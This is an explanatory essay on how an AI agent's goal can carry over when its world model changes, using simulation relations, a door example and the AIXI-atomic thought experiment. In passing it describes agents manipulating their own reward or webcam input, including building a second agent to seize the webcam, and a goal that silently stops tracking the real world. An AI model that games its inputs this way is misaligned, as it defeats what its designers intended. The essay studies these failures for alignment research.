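# Must a new world model simulate the old one, or be simulated by it, for an agent's goals to carry over?

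## Goals, world models and what it means for one model to simulate another

An agent needs a world model to plan. A world model, which many writers call an ontology, is a set of states the world can be in, with rules for how the agent's actions change the state and what the agent observes in each one. A goal is often written as a utility function, which gives every state in the model a number, higher for better states. If the agent comes to believe in a different set of states, the old function doesn't give them values, even though nobody has changed their mind about what the agent should do.

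*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this situation an ontological crisis. Somebody first stated the agent's goal in terms of one model, O0, and the agent now takes its successor, O1, to be more accurate. The utility function U maps the states of O0 to real numbers, so the agent cannot plan until it has some way of scoring the states of O1.

De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics and whose goal is to hold a region of space at a particular temperature. The goal is easy to define in this model because temperature depends on how atoms move, and the model tracks atoms. When quantum physics replaces the classical model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may contain no reference to them. The agent now knows more physics but lacks a rule for which quantum states count as warm.

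The tutorial *ontology identification* gives a parallel example about diamonds. Programmers who know atomic physics but not nuclear physics build an AI whose model contains carbon atoms as basic objects of type 6, each with a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function counts the type-6 objects bonded to exactly four others. Once the AI learns about protons and neutrons, its best model has no basic objects of type 6, so the utility function has nothing to count. Something similar can happen to people. The wiki entry *Ontological Crisis*, by pedrochaves and TerminalAwareness, describes a believer who loses faith in God and finds that motives built on the old view no longer make sense.

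A goal defined over the agent's own inputs would survive any revision of its world model, because the set of possible input sequences stays the same whatever the agent believes about their causes. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, has a goal of this kind, since it maximizes the values that arrive in its reward channel. De Blanc finds this approach unsatisfactory because people who build an agent want it to change something outside itself, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that change, which the agent may learn to manipulate. In the diamond tutorial's version, an AIXI that wants camera images of diamonds could build a second agent to seize its webcam and show it pictures. The goal therefore has to be about states of the world, so any revision of what those states are can affect it.

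De Blanc expects that, in practice, an agent would spread its belief over many models. The programmers would define the utility function on one model, and an automatic procedure would carry it over to the others before the agent starts running. Two models are enough to show why carrying it over is difficult.

### Transition systems and simulation

Comparing two models requires a common format, and computer scientists use labelled transition systems. Sobociński, in *Bisimulation, Games & Hennessy Milner logic*, defines such a system as a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition relation made up of triples (p, a, p′), each meaning that action a can lead from state p to state p′. The same action may lead from one state to several others, in which case the model does not specify which transition will happen. Katoen (2007), in *Simulation Preorder*, a lecture on automatic program checking,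 also labels each state with the basic facts that hold there.

For an agent, the actions are what it can do, and the labels can be what it can observe. De Blanc's models are almost transition systems of this kind. Each has a finite set of hidden states. At every time step it takes in a "motor symbol", moves to a new state and outputs a "sensor symbol". But his models assign probabilities to the steps and observations, whereas a plain transition system records only which steps are possible.

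Now take two such systems, M and N, with the same actions and the same stock of labels. M simulates N if there is a relation that pairs states of N with states of M and meets three conditions:

1. Every starting state of N has a partner among the starting states of M.
2. Partners carry the same label.
3. Whenever n and m are partners and N has a step from n to n′ under some action, M has a step under the same action from m to some m′, and n′ and m′ are partners too.

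The conditions on starting states and labels come from Katoen, and the matching of actions comes from Sobociński. Condition 3 is easiest to picture as a game. One player picks any available step of N. The other must answer with a step of M that has the same action and leads to a state with the same label, and play continues from the two new states. M simulates N if the second player can always answer.

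M can match any whole run of N by matching it one step at a time. N may not be able to match every run of M, because M may have steps that N lacks and may continue where N has stopped. M, the simulating model, is therefore at least as permissive as N.

One model can simulate another in this sense without either running inside the other on a computer. The notion goes back to Milner (1971), who wanted to define, in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, when two programs carry out the same algorithm even if they store their data differently. Milner's relation is a quasi-ordering, meaning that every program simulates itself, and if L simulates M and M simulates N, then L simulates N. The definition above is also a quasi-ordering, so if an agent revises its model many times and each new model passes a simulation test in a given direction against the one before it, the last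 model passes that test against the first.

A bisimulation is a single relation that is a simulation in both directions. *Modal Logic for Simulation, Refinement, and Mutual Ignorance* (van Ditmarsch, French and colleagues, 2025) divides the definition into three clauses. "Atoms" requires related states to have the same label, "forth" requires the second system to match every step of the first, and "back" requires the first to match every step of the second. A simulation needs only atoms and forth.

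Two models can simulate each other without being bisimilar. *Refinement Modal Logic* (Bozzelli, van Ditmarsch and colleagues, 2012) gives a small example in which every state carries the same label. One system is a chain, 1 → 2 → 3. The other is a fork, with a long branch 4 → 5 → 6 and a short branch 4 → 7 that ends there. The fork simulates the chain because its long branch copies it. The chain also simulates the fork if we pair 4 with 1, 5 with 2, 6 with 3, and 7 with 2. Pairing 7 with 2 is allowed because 7 has no steps that 2 would have to match.

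But no single relation is a simulation in both directions. Such a relation would have to pair the starting states 1 and 4. The chain can match the fork's step to 7 only by stepping to 2, so the relation would also have to pair 7 with 2. That fails because 2 has a step that 7 cannot match. An agent would care about this difference, because its first move may leave it stranded in the fork but not in the chain.

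Katoen describes a special case in which mutual simulation and bisimulation coincide. In these systems, no state has two different successors with the same label and no two starting states have the same label, so the label determines which step in one system must match a given step in the other.

### A door and three revisions

A world with one action and one door is enough to show how a revision can stand to the model it replaces. The door starts closed and the agent can push it. In the old model, a push leaves the door either open or stuck, and nothing happens after that. Each state's label is its name. The goal is to have the door open, so U(open) = 1 and U(stuck) = 0. (The closed door, where every model starts, can score 0 throughout and plays no further part.)

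Three successors differ from the old model only in what a push can do. A narrowing revision removes possibilities, so here a push can only leave the door stuck. A widening revision adds possibilities, so a push can leave the door open, stuck or broken. A contradicting revision does both, so a push can leave the door stuck or broken, but not open.

| Model | Possible results of a push | Does the old model simulate it? | Does it simulate the old model? |
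|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowing | stuck | yes | no |
| Widening | open, stuck, broken | no | yes |
| Contradicting | stuck, broken | no | no |

Each entry requires checking only one pairing. Partners must share a label, and no label occurs twice in a model, so closed can only pair with closed, open with open, and so on.

The narrowing model has a single step, from closed to stuck. The old model has that step too, so it simulates the narrowing model. To simulate the old model, the narrowing model would have to match the old step from closed to open with a step to a state labelled "open", and it has no such state.

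The directions are reversed for the widening model, which simulates the old model but is not simulated by it. Its steps to open and stuck match every step the old model can take, but the old model has no step to match its step to broken. The contradicting model and the old model do not simulate each other, because the old model cannot match the contradicting model's step to broken and the contradicting model cannot match the old model's step to open.

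All these results depend on the labels. Without them, the old model and its three successors are bisimilar, because each amounts to one push followed by nothing. Coarser labels can also change a result. If the agent's only sensor reports "open" or "not open", stuck and broken carry the same label, so the old model now simulates the contradicting one. The contradicting model also becomes bisimilar to the narrowing one, because a push always ends in "not open" in both.

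So a simulation test needs labels that the two models already share, and it is not obvious where these should come from in an ontological crisis. De Blanc holds the motor and sensor symbols fixed, as properties of the agent's body. That is reasonable, but the labels then record what the agent can sense, which may be less than what it cares about. The door example assumes that "open" and "stuck" mean the same thing in every model.

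The number of states doesn't reliably show which kind of revision has taken place. Suppose the new model has two states labelled "stuck", one caused by rust and one by a bolt, and no "open" state. It has as many outcomes as the old model and distinguishes them more finely, but the old model still simulates it, with both stuck states paired with the old one. Bozzelli and colleagues make the general point that a simulated model may be part of an enlarged copy of the model that simulates it, rather than part of that model itself. In the enlarged copy, one original state can appear several times with different futures.

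Plain simulation also does not account for probability. If the push opens the door 99 times in 100 in one model and once in 100 in another, the two models still have the same possible steps, so they are bisimilar as transition systems. An agent that maximizes expected utility would treat them very differently.

### "Refines" and "abstracts"

Much of the literature describes these relations with the verbs "refine" and "abstract", but authors disagree about which model refines or abstracts which. For van Ditmarsch and colleagues, "M′ refines M" means that M simulates M′. They interpret this in terms of knowledge. Refining a model rules things out and leaves the agent better informed, while moving to a model that simulates the current one leaves the agent less informed. On this usage, the narrowing door model refines the old one. Katoen's usage agrees, since he counts deleting transitions as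 refinement. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues complain that even within this tradition, "refinement" can mean either the relation or the resulting model.

Software engineers associate the word "refinement" with added detail. In *Forward and Backward Simulations* (Lynch and Vaandrager, 1995), a refinement is a function from the states of one system, typically a detailed implementation, to the states of its specification, such that the specification has steps corresponding to every step of the implementation. The formal direction is the same as in the logicians' definition, because the specification can match whatever the implementation does. The intuition is different, though. Bozzelli and colleagues note that their refinements reduce an agent's uncertainty, which is "perhaps contrary" to the idea of filling in a specification. They reconcile the two by pointing out that the extra detail needs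 extra labels, and that a program usually becomes more deterministic as its author fills it in.

The usage that matters most for ontological crises has the opposite direction. Armstrong's *technical model refinement formalism* (2020) describes a model by its features, the set of environments it allows, and a probability distribution over them. A new model refines an old one if some part of the new set of environments maps onto the whole old set, and the probabilities carried back along that map are at least as good as the old ones. One of his examples is "environment extension", where the new model keeps all the old environments and adds more.

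If the results of a push are treated as environments, the widening door model can be a refinement in Armstrong's sense. The narrowing model cannot, because its single outcome does not map onto both of the old model's outcomes. (An agent could avoid this by keeping "open" in the set and giving it probability zero, which Armstrong would class as an improvement in the probabilities.) The two senses of "refinement" therefore describe opposite revisions of the door model.

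Knowing that one model abstracts another also doesn't settle which of them simulates the other. Katoen builds an abstract system by merging states that share a label and keeping every step between them, so the abstract system simulates the concrete one. This is over-approximation, which adds new paths while preserving the original ones, according to *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013). Other methods, such as the one in *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement*, restrict the paths instead.

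The direction of "simulates" has changed over time. *where simulation came from* (2025), an essay on the history of the term, reproduces part of a handwritten memo by Milner from 1970. In it, Milner observes that programmers often choose an awkward representation for their data because it runs faster, while still thinking in terms of a more natural one. He wanted to show how "the real program simulates (in a precise sense) the ideal program", where the real program is the more detailed one. Later writers on program checking usually reverse this direction and have the abstract model simulate the detailed one. Under the three conditions given earlier, "M simulates N" means only that M can match the steps of N, and either model may be the more detailed or the more accurate.

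### What a conservativeness condition would have to deliver

A conservativeness condition is a test applied to a new model before an agent adopts it, where passing guarantees that the old goal is preserved. The name is an analogy with conservative extensions in logic, which enlarge a theory without proving anything new in its old vocabulary. Pärnpuu (2016), in the University of Tartu thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, informally states the aim as connecting ontologies to a system's goals so that a change in the ontology does not change the effect of the goal.

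For an agent's goal to carry over to a new world model, the goal has to give a value to every state of that model and mean what it meant before.

When the door model gains a third state, broken, the old utility function has no score for it. Setting U(broken) to any number, such as 0, 1 or 17, makes the function cover every state. Choosing the number that continues the old goal is harder, because it depends on why someone wanted the door open. If they wanted to get through, a door hanging off its hinges may be as good as an open one. If they wanted a working door, broken is worse than stuck. The old utility function doesn't record the reason, which wasn't needed to score only two outcomes.

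De Blanc's general method for carrying a goal over is to find a map φ from the states of O1 to the states of O0 and score each new state x by U(φ(x)). This is called pulling the utility function back. (His φ may return a probability distribution over old states instead of a single one.) For the broken door, this means choosing an old state to stand in for "broken" instead of choosing a number, which is no easier.

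Coverage is automatic with the narrowing door. Its one outcome, stuck, already scores 0, and that score carries over if "stuck" has kept its meaning. But the goal then gives the agent no reason to do one thing rather than another, since every result it now thinks possible is worth the same. Whether this counts as the goal surviving depends partly on what one wanted from the condition. If the door really cannot open, the agent's indifference at least reflects its situation accurately.

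A goal can also assign a value to every state and still go badly wrong. In the diamond tutorial, one variant of the agent can entertain universes with many kinds of physics, and its utility function returns 0 wherever it finds no basic carbon atoms. After the agent discovers nuclear physics, it stops caring about what its actions do in almost all the universes it thinks likely. It acts instead on the tiny remaining probability that carbon is fundamental after all and that something, perhaps a giant computer made of classical atoms, is feeding it misleading evidence. The programmers wanted diamonds in the actual universe, and the utility function no longer represents that goal.

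The candidate requirements differ in what they ask of the two models:

- The old model must simulate the new one, so that every step in the new model has a counterpart among states the old goal already scores.
- The new model must simulate the old one, so that whatever the old model allowed is still possible.
- Each model must simulate the other, preferably through one bisimulation, and de Blanc's own method searches for the pair of maps that comes closest to this.
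- Some translation must link the states or concepts of the new model to those of the old one, whether or not the two models behave alike.
- The models need not stand in any particular relation, and the agent or its designers decide afresh what in the new model the goal refers to.

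## Requiring the new model to be simulated by the old one

De Blanc's method pulls a utility function back along a map φ, which must run from the new model to the old one and cover every new state the agent might be in. A map in the other direction would show which new states correspond to "open" and "stuck", but any new state that no old state maps to would have no utility.

If the old model simulates the new one, a suitable map φ always exists. Every starting state of the new model has a partner in the old model, and whenever a new state has a partner, so does every state one step after it. Every state the new model can reach therefore has a partner, and choosing one for each gives φ. After a narrowing revision, the agent can still score every state it can reach.

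The same argument works for goals about whole runs. Someone might want the door open within three pushes, or might add up the scores of all the states in a run. The old model can match any run of the new one, so each new run can get its score from an old run that matches it.

### Claims about everything that can happen

Engineers who verify programs and circuits have relied on this direction of simulation for decades. The system they want to check often has too many states to search, so they build a smaller, more permissive model that simulates it and check that instead. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994), in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, used this method to verify an arithmetic circuit with 64 registers of 64 bits each and more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states.

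Engineers build the small, permissive abstract model by merging states, as Katoen does, with a function that sends each real state to an abstract one. According to *Abstraction and Abstraction Refinement*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Model Checking*, this is the form of abstraction that engineers use most. When an agent changes its world model, the old model corresponds to the abstract model and the new one to the circuit.

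Take the claim "the door never breaks", meaning that the model cannot reach any state labelled "broken". If this is true of an old model M, and M simulates the new model N, then it is true of N as well:

1. Suppose the claim is false of N. Then N has a run n₀ → n₁ → … → nₖ that begins in a starting state and ends in a state labelled "broken".
2. Every starting state of N has a partner among the starting states of M, so n₀ has a partner m₀.
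3. M can match each step of the run in turn. This gives a run m₀ → m₁ → … → mₖ of M in which every mᵢ is a partner of nᵢ.
4. Partners carry the same label, so mₖ has the label "broken". M can reach mₖ, which contradicts the claim about M.

The result holds beyond the door example. Clarke and colleagues prove it for every formula in a logic whose only way of generalizing over runs is "on every run from here". If such a formula is true in the simulating model, it is also true in the simulated one.

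Guarantees that hold in the new model may not hold in the old one. Veith's *Branching Time Model Checking and Abstraction* gives the example of a traffic light with the states red, yellow and green. Merging yellow and green into one state, "go", produces a light that can stay on "go" forever. The claim that the light always turns red again is true of the real light but false of the merged one. An agent whose old model was the merged light would have worried that the light might never turn red again, a possibility its new model rules out. A narrowing revision can therefore add guarantees of this kind to the ones the agent already had.

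Claims that something will eventually happen need more care. Pichon-Pharabod, in *Hoare logic and Model checking*, calls their preservation "very fragile" because it depends on every state having a next step. For example, a new model might consist of a closed door and no steps at all. The old door model simulates it, since there are no steps to match. The door in the new model never breaks, but it also never opens, even if the old model guaranteed that it would. Clarke and colleagues avoid the problem by giving every state that has no next step a step back to itself, so that no run ever stops. The old model then fails to simulate the new one, because the old door cannot stay closed after a push.

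For an agent, the most useful claims about all runs concern policies, which are rules that pick each action from what the agent has observed so far. Suppose a policy is safe in the old model, meaning that it never leads to a state that scores below c. If the agent follows the same policy in the new model, the old model can match every run that results. Each run and its match have the same labels, so the policy picks the same actions in both, and the old run never drops below c. If each new state takes its score from its partner on the matching run, the new run never drops below c either, so the policy is still safe.

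This guarantee covers only the worst case. Plain simulation ignores probabilities, so a policy's expected utility can fall sharply even when its worst-case utility does not.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for giving AI systems quantitative safety guarantees, relies on the same relation. It defines a guaranteed safe system partly by its world model, which should cover every future effect that matters to the safety specification and, where feasible, allow for more than can really happen. One of the most demanding options is a world model formally verified as a "sound abstraction" of fundamental physical laws, which a footnote also calls a "reverse simulation".

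### One new state with several old partners

In the argument about policies, each score came from a particular partner. But a simulation is a relation, so it may pair one new state with several old states that have different utilities.

Suppose the labels are readings from a sensor that reports only "open" or "not open". In the old model, a push can leave the door open, stuck or broken, with utilities 1, 0 and −5. The agent can also walk away, which has utility −1. In the new model, a push always leaves the door jammed, and the sensor reads "not open". The old model can match that step by moving to either stuck or broken, so either can serve as φ(jammed). If φ(jammed) = stuck, pushing has utility 0 and the agent should push, but if φ(jammed) = broken, pushing has utility −5 and it should walk away.

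If each label records a score as well as a sensor reading, partners always have equal scores, so it no longer matters which partner the agent picks. But the new states need labels before the test can start, and their scores are exactly what the agent is trying to find out. The agent could instead ask whether any scoring of the new states lets the old model simulate the new one, but this can leave more than one possibility. The jammed door could have a score of 0, which pairs it with stuck, or −5, which pairs it with broken.

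Sometimes the states' behaviour determines which old state a new one matches. Suppose a second push can free the jammed door, and the old model allowed this for a stuck door but not for a broken one. Then only "stuck" can match what the jammed door does next, so the jammed door's score has to be 0. This works when old states with different values also behave differently. If they differ only in value, a person has to supply the label.

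People who compare formal languages for concurrent programs have faced much the same problem. *Comparing Process Calculi Using Encodings* (Peters, 2019) points out that matching the steps of two programs is a trivial test unless it also compares what an observer can see. But two languages may not have the same observable events. One remedy is to add a "success" process to both languages and require that a program can reach success exactly when its translation can. This is in effect a utility label with two values, and it works because the researchers stipulate what success is in both languages.

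Clarke and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by using a function, which gives every real state exactly one abstract counterpart. The function comes from an engineer who already knows what the program's variables mean. An agent that has just discovered a new physics may have no one who knows what the new model's variables mean, and requiring the old model to simulate the new one doesn't provide that knowledge.

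### Losing the means to reach the goal

"The agent can open the door" means that the agent opens it on some run, and a narrowing revision may remove that run. Clarke and colleagues note the same limit on their method. Merging states adds behaviour, so the abstract model may have a run that the real system lacks, and a claim that some run exists may not carry over to the real system. They recommend proving the stronger claim that the system makes progress on every run. One of the three authors adds in a footnote that people should want this anyway, preferring "systems that will do something useful to those that might".

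An agent can lose a lot this way even if every outcome stays possible. Pichon-Pharabod's lecture uses Milner's example of two vending machines. The nice machine takes a coin and then lets the customer choose tea or coffee. The bad machine selects the drink itself when it takes the coin. The nice machine simulates the bad one because it can serve whichever drink the bad one selects. If an agent that wants coffee moves from a model of the nice machine to a model of the bad one, it still thinks coffee is possible and scores it the same, but it can no longer make sure of getting any.

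A defender of the requirement can answer that it was meant only to protect the goal's meaning, and that the goal's prospects are a matter of fact. If the machine really does choose for itself, an agent that believed otherwise would plan badly. This seems right for correct revisions. But the test only compares the two models with each other, so a mistaken revision that deletes a choice the agent really has also passes, and no later revision that passes can restore that choice.

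### Things the old model has no room for

*Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), a paper in decision theory, follows earlier work by Karni and Vierø in distinguishing two ways an agent can become more aware. The agent can draw finer distinctions among the states it already considered, or the set of states itself can get larger. The requirement allows finer distinctions, such as the one between a door stuck with rust and a door stuck with a bolt. It rules out a larger set of states if the agent can reach one whose label is new. This restriction matters in science, where a discovery often adds a kind of thing that the previous theory didn't contain.

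The requirement also rules out some ordinary revisions. In an example of de Blanc's, an agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares and then learns that there are five. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Three moves right from the left end take the agent to the right end in the old model but leave it one square short in the new one. The old model cannot respond to those moves in any other way, so it does not simulate the new one. Yet the agent's goal is to stand at the right end, and that goal still seems clear in a corridor of five squares.

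One reply is that the programmers should have made the old model more permissive. A corridor model could leave the number of squares open, and a door model could include a state called "something else". *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a version of this for human behaviour, which is too complicated to model both accurately and intelligibly. The world model can allow a range of things people might do without predicting which will happen.

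A drawback of a permissive model is that every possibility the programmers add is one more way for a claim about all runs to be false. The catch-all state, "something else", also has a single utility, which the agent would have to apply to a broken hinge, a house fire and a much better door. The programmers could divide this state into several with different utilities, but they would need to foresee the outcomes, and the state is there to cover outcomes they did not foresee.

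Another reply is that current physics may already be good enough. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that the best current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and that effects such as quantum gravity appear irrelevant to present AI systems. The safety specification can include a condition that the system never leaves those domains. The Arbital article *Ontology identification problem* argues instead that designers should not assume they know the final ontology, since people have known about quantum fields for less than a century. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because a safety specification can keep a limited system within well-understood conditions, while an agent with the goal of turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond has a reason to leave them.

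Another problem is technical and easier to repair. Condition 3 matches steps one for one, but a more detailed model often takes many small steps where the old model takes one. Pichon-Pharabod describes a looser definition in which a run may stay in the same state for any finite number of steps, so one old step can cover several new ones. Under this definition, claims about the very next step lose their meaning, but few goals depend on them.

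### AIXI-atomic

Making the old model more permissive has its own limit, as a thought experiment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrates. It begins with the problem of getting AIXI to make diamonds. AIXI's hypotheses are all the computer programs that could turn its actions into its observations. Even if one of these programs contains a perfect model of the world, nobody knows how to look inside an arbitrary program and count the diamonds. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to a general class of utility functions, but these apply to the agent's history of actions and observations, so they don't locate the diamonds either.

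Yudkowsky therefore restricts AIXI-atomic to hypotheses about universes made of classical atoms, all written in one fixed format, so that the diamond-counting utility function can apply to any of them. In the tutorial *ontology identification*, these universes contain up to 10¹⁰⁰ particles spread over up to 10⁵⁰ light-years. The agent has unlimited computing power and runs on a single machine that nothing can damage. It also has a simple rule for working out what its webcam would show in any of these universes.

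Classical physics already had serious problems by 1900. It predicts, for instance, that a warm object gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths, which physicists call the ultraviolet catastrophe. Yudkowsky supposes that AIXI-atomic's programmers have patched the rules by hand, so the agent starts with a theory that fits everything anyone had observed when they built it.

The agent then gives each atomic universe a prior probability and updates these probabilities on what its webcam shows. For each available action, it calculates how much diamond each universe would contain over some finite period, assuming that its future self will keep updating and maximizing in the same way. It takes the action with the highest probability-weighted average amount of diamond, then repeats the cycle.

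In our universe, this agent would eventually see the results of nuclear and quantum experiments that its programmers didn't know about. A person who wanted diamonds would probably conclude that a carbon atom is one whose nucleus has six protons, and keep pursuing diamonds. AIXI-atomic has no hypothesis in which nuclei have parts, so it has to explain the results with classical atoms. The simplest such explanation is an enormous computer, built out of classical atoms, that calculates what quantum physics would predict and sends the pictures to the webcam.

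The agent then tries to maximize the amount of diamond in the universe that contains this computer. According to Arbital, it is not obvious how the agent would behave. But there is no reason to expect it to turn much of our universe into diamond, because it doesn't believe that our universe, as we understand it, exists.

One can also describe AIXI-atomic as an agent that cares only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon atoms. The variant mentioned earlier, which can believe in other kinds of physics but finds no carbon atoms there to count, behaves in the same way. Suppose it gives quantum universes a total probability q and a fixed utility c (0 in the tutorial). Let E(a) be the amount of diamond that AIXI-atomic expects from action a. The variant's expected utility is then

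(1 − q) · E(a) + q · c.

The term q · c is the same for every action, so the two agents rank all actions identically as long as q is below 1. According to Arbital, an agent that refuses to believe in a kind of universe therefore behaves the same as one that is indifferent to everything in it.

The hypercomputer and the purely atomic hypotheses are deliberately unrealistic. A practical agent would represent an airplane in terms of its wings when thinking about aerodynamics and use atoms only for chemistry. Arbital predicts that such an agent would have problems earlier than AIXI-atomic, because it would find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered any new physics.

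### The giant computer and the simulation relation

AIXI-atomic does not directly test the requirement, although its old model, classical physics, could be said to "simulate" quantum physics. The giant computer simulates quantum physics in the everyday sense, by storing numbers that stand for quantum states and updating them with a program. This encoding is different from the relation between models that the requirement is about.

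However, such an encoding can let the old model simulate the new one if the labels are loose enough. Suppose the labels are what the webcam shows, and each tick of the agent's clock counts as one step. The old model is the collection of all classical atomic universes, and the new model is a quantum universe. We can pair each quantum state with an atomic universe containing a giant computer that stores a description of that state and sends the same picture to the webcam. When the agent acts and the quantum state changes, the computer calculates the change and sends the next picture. The labels and steps both match, so the old model simulates the new one.

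The same construction works for any new model that a large enough atomic computer can run, such as a universe governed by magic or a game of chess. A test that all these models pass does not protect the goal. The resulting scores are also arbitrary, because φ maps a quantum universe full of diamonds to an atomic universe that contains a computer. The number of diamonds in the atomic universe depends on what else it contains. There could be none, or a million behind the computer, and the webcam would show the same pictures.

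Stricter labels that also record the number of diamonds are of limited help, because someone has to decide how many diamonds each quantum state contains. If only fundamental carbon counts, the number is always zero, and the old model can match every quantum state with a computer in a universe without diamonds. The quantum model passes the test, but the agent is indifferent to everything in it. If nuclei with six protons count as carbon, the old model can still simulate the quantum model, for example with a machine that builds or destroys real atomic diamonds whenever the computer's internal diamond count changes. The scores are then correct, but only because someone redefined "carbon" before the test.

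Peters reports a similar difficulty in comparing programming languages. Researchers add criteria to rule out meaningless encodings but have not agreed on a set that does so in general.

AIXI-atomic never adopts the quantum model, so it does not need any of these pairings. If we ignore probabilities, we can treat it as starting with every classical atomic universe and removing those that its observations contradict. The remaining universes are always a subset of the original ones, so the original model simulates every later model, even if the labels record every atom. The agent's utility function covers every state it believes in, and "diamond" keeps its original definition. The agent meets the strict form of the requirement at every step, but it still ends up caring about diamonds in a universe that doesn't exist.

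## Requiring the new model to simulate the old one

AIXI-atomic's goal keeps its definition because the agent never believes in anything its programmers left out. Requiring the new model to simulate the old one instead lets an agent learn about new things, because the new model can contain any number of extra states and steps as long as it can match every step the old model can take.

The main argument for this requirement is that whatever the agent could do in the old model, it can still do in the new one. For example, "the door can open" means that some run from a starting state ends in a state labelled "open". If the old model has such a run, the new model has a matching run that also ends in a state labelled "open".

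Requiring the new model to simulate the old one preserves choices as well as outcomes. Any model that simulates Milner's nice vending machine must contain a state in which the customer can choose tea or coffee. The agent therefore cannot move from the nice machine to the bad one, a change that the requirement in the previous section allowed.

But this requires only that the new model can match each step of the old one, not that it always will. Suppose the new model describes a machine that offers the same choice but sometimes swallows the coin and stops. This model simulates the old one, since it can match every step by not swallowing the coin. In the old model, an agent that wanted coffee had a plan that guaranteed it. In the new model, the agent can still get coffee, but no plan guarantees it because the machine may swallow the coin.

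In the widening door example, a push can now leave the door open, stuck or broken. "The door can open" is still true, but the requirement also fails to preserve "the door never breaks", which was true of the old model and is false of the new one. If doors do break, the agent is better off knowing it. However, U(broken) is undefined, so a policy that never scored below 0 in the old model can now end in a state with no score.

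### Scores for the old outcomes only

When the new model simulates the old one, every state the old model can reach has at least one partner in the new model. Choosing one partner for each gives a map ψ from old states to new ones, and the new utilities can be defined by U′(ψ(s)) = U(s). This map runs in the opposite direction to de Blanc's φ. It fixes utilities only for the new states in its image, which for the widening door are closed, open and stuck.

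The agent can easily fill part of the gap. If the new model has two stuck states, one caused by rust and one by a bolt, ψ picks only one of them, but the agent can give both the old score because both are partners of the old stuck state. Coarse labels can cause the reverse problem, as they did with the jammed door, where two old states with different scores share one partner. Finer labels can prevent this. Neither repair helps with "broken", which has no partner in the old model.

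The missing score can decide what the agent should do. Suppose the new model gives a push a 50% chance of opening the door, a 40% chance of leaving it stuck and a 10% chance of breaking it. Write u for the unknown utility of a broken door. The expected utility of pushing is

0.5 · 1 + 0.4 · 0 + 0.1 · u = 0.5 + 0.1u.

If the agent could instead ring the bell for a guaranteed 0.3, it should push when u is greater than −2 and ring when u is less than −2. The old goal gives no information about whether u is above or below −2.

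The agent can make some choices without knowing u. If two ways of pushing are equally likely to break the door, their expected scores contain the same term in u, which cancels when the agent compares them. The agent could also assume that u lies between 0 and 1, the range of the old scores. Pushing would then be worth between 0.5 and 0.6, which is better than ringing. But this assumption is a judgement about how bad a broken door can be. An agent that scored every unfamiliar state as a disaster would avoid everything it had learned about from the new model, and an agent that scored them all as neutral would be careless with them.

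### Post's correspondence principle

Philosophers of science have discussed a similar requirement for scientific theories. In 1971 Heinz Post proposed a "general correspondence principle", modeled on a principle that Niels Bohr and others relied on while constructing quantum mechanics in the 1920s (Hartmann 2002, *On correspondence*). They expected the new theory to account, within certain limits, for the well-confirmed phenomena of classical physics. Under Post's general version, any acceptable new theory should account for its predecessor by "degenerating" into it under the conditions in which tests have confirmed the predecessor well.

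Hartmann writes the refined version of the principle as

S* = T(L|Q).

S* is the well-confirmed part of the old theory. Q is a condition that restricts the new theory to roughly the old one's domain, and T translates the restricted theory into the old vocabulary. For example, when special relativity replaces classical mechanics, Q restricts the theory to speeds far below that of light.

Like the simulation requirement, Post's principle requires the new theory to reproduce what the old one got right and leaves it free to add more. It is more lenient because it covers only the confirmed part of the old theory and allows an approximate match. It also includes a translation, T, which simulation lacks. T runs from the new theory to the old one, as de Blanc's φ does, so an agent could use it to pull its utility function back to the new theory. It could do this only for states that meet condition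 Q, and the others would have no score, like the broken door.

Even inside the old domain, the new theory may contain something with no counterpart in the old one. Hartmann reports an example from the philosopher Hans Radder: the formula E = m₀c² for the energy of a particle at rest. The formula stays the same as speeds fall towards zero, and it doesn't become an equation of classical mechanics. An agent with a goal about energy would therefore have to decide whether rest energy counts, even if nothing around it ever moves fast.

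One of Post's favorite examples is the periodic table. Quantum mechanics changed what chemists think an atom is, but the ordering of the elements stayed the same. Post concluded that the lower levels of a theory, which are closer to the evidence, are more stable than the higher ones. *To What Physics Corresponds* (Saunders, 1993) quotes Post's claim that a successor keeps much of its predecessor's lower theoretical structure, including "patterns" and "internal connections" as well as laws and experimental facts.

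The diamond-making agent's goal depended on both levels. Its utility function counted basic objects of type 6, and carbon is still the sixth element but no longer a basic object. If Post is right, programmers who want a goal to last should state it in terms of low-level patterns. But the lowest level is what the agent's sensors report, and de Blanc rejected goals defined at that level because an agent can satisfy them by manipulating its own inputs.

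Post meant the principle both as a description of the history of science and as a rule. He believed it had held for 300 years with one apparent exception, and he advised scientists to put theories that violate it in the "wastepaper basket". The exception is quantum mechanics, which does not strictly reduce to classical mechanics. Post thought it failed to do so because it was incomplete. An agent that applied his rule strictly would reject quantum mechanics and keep explaining quantum experiments in classical terms, much as AIXI-atomic does.

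Most people who defend a correspondence principle are less strict. Hartmann notes that Radder, Saunders and others emphasize the many particular correspondences that do hold between quantum and classical mechanics, but these also have limits. Liboff (1984), in *The correspondence principle revisited*, shows that quantum mechanics does not always become classical as the principal quantum number grows without limit, contrary to the common textbook statement. Even a particle in a cubical box is a counterexample.

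Hartmann lists weaker kinds of correspondence, which would protect different goals. In "numerical correspondence", two theories agree on the values of certain quantities. For example, Bohr's model of the hydrogen atom gives nearly the same spectrum as quantum mechanics, although the two start from very different assumptions. An agent that switched from Bohr's model to quantum mechanics could keep a goal about the color of hydrogen's light but not one about the path of an electron around the nucleus.

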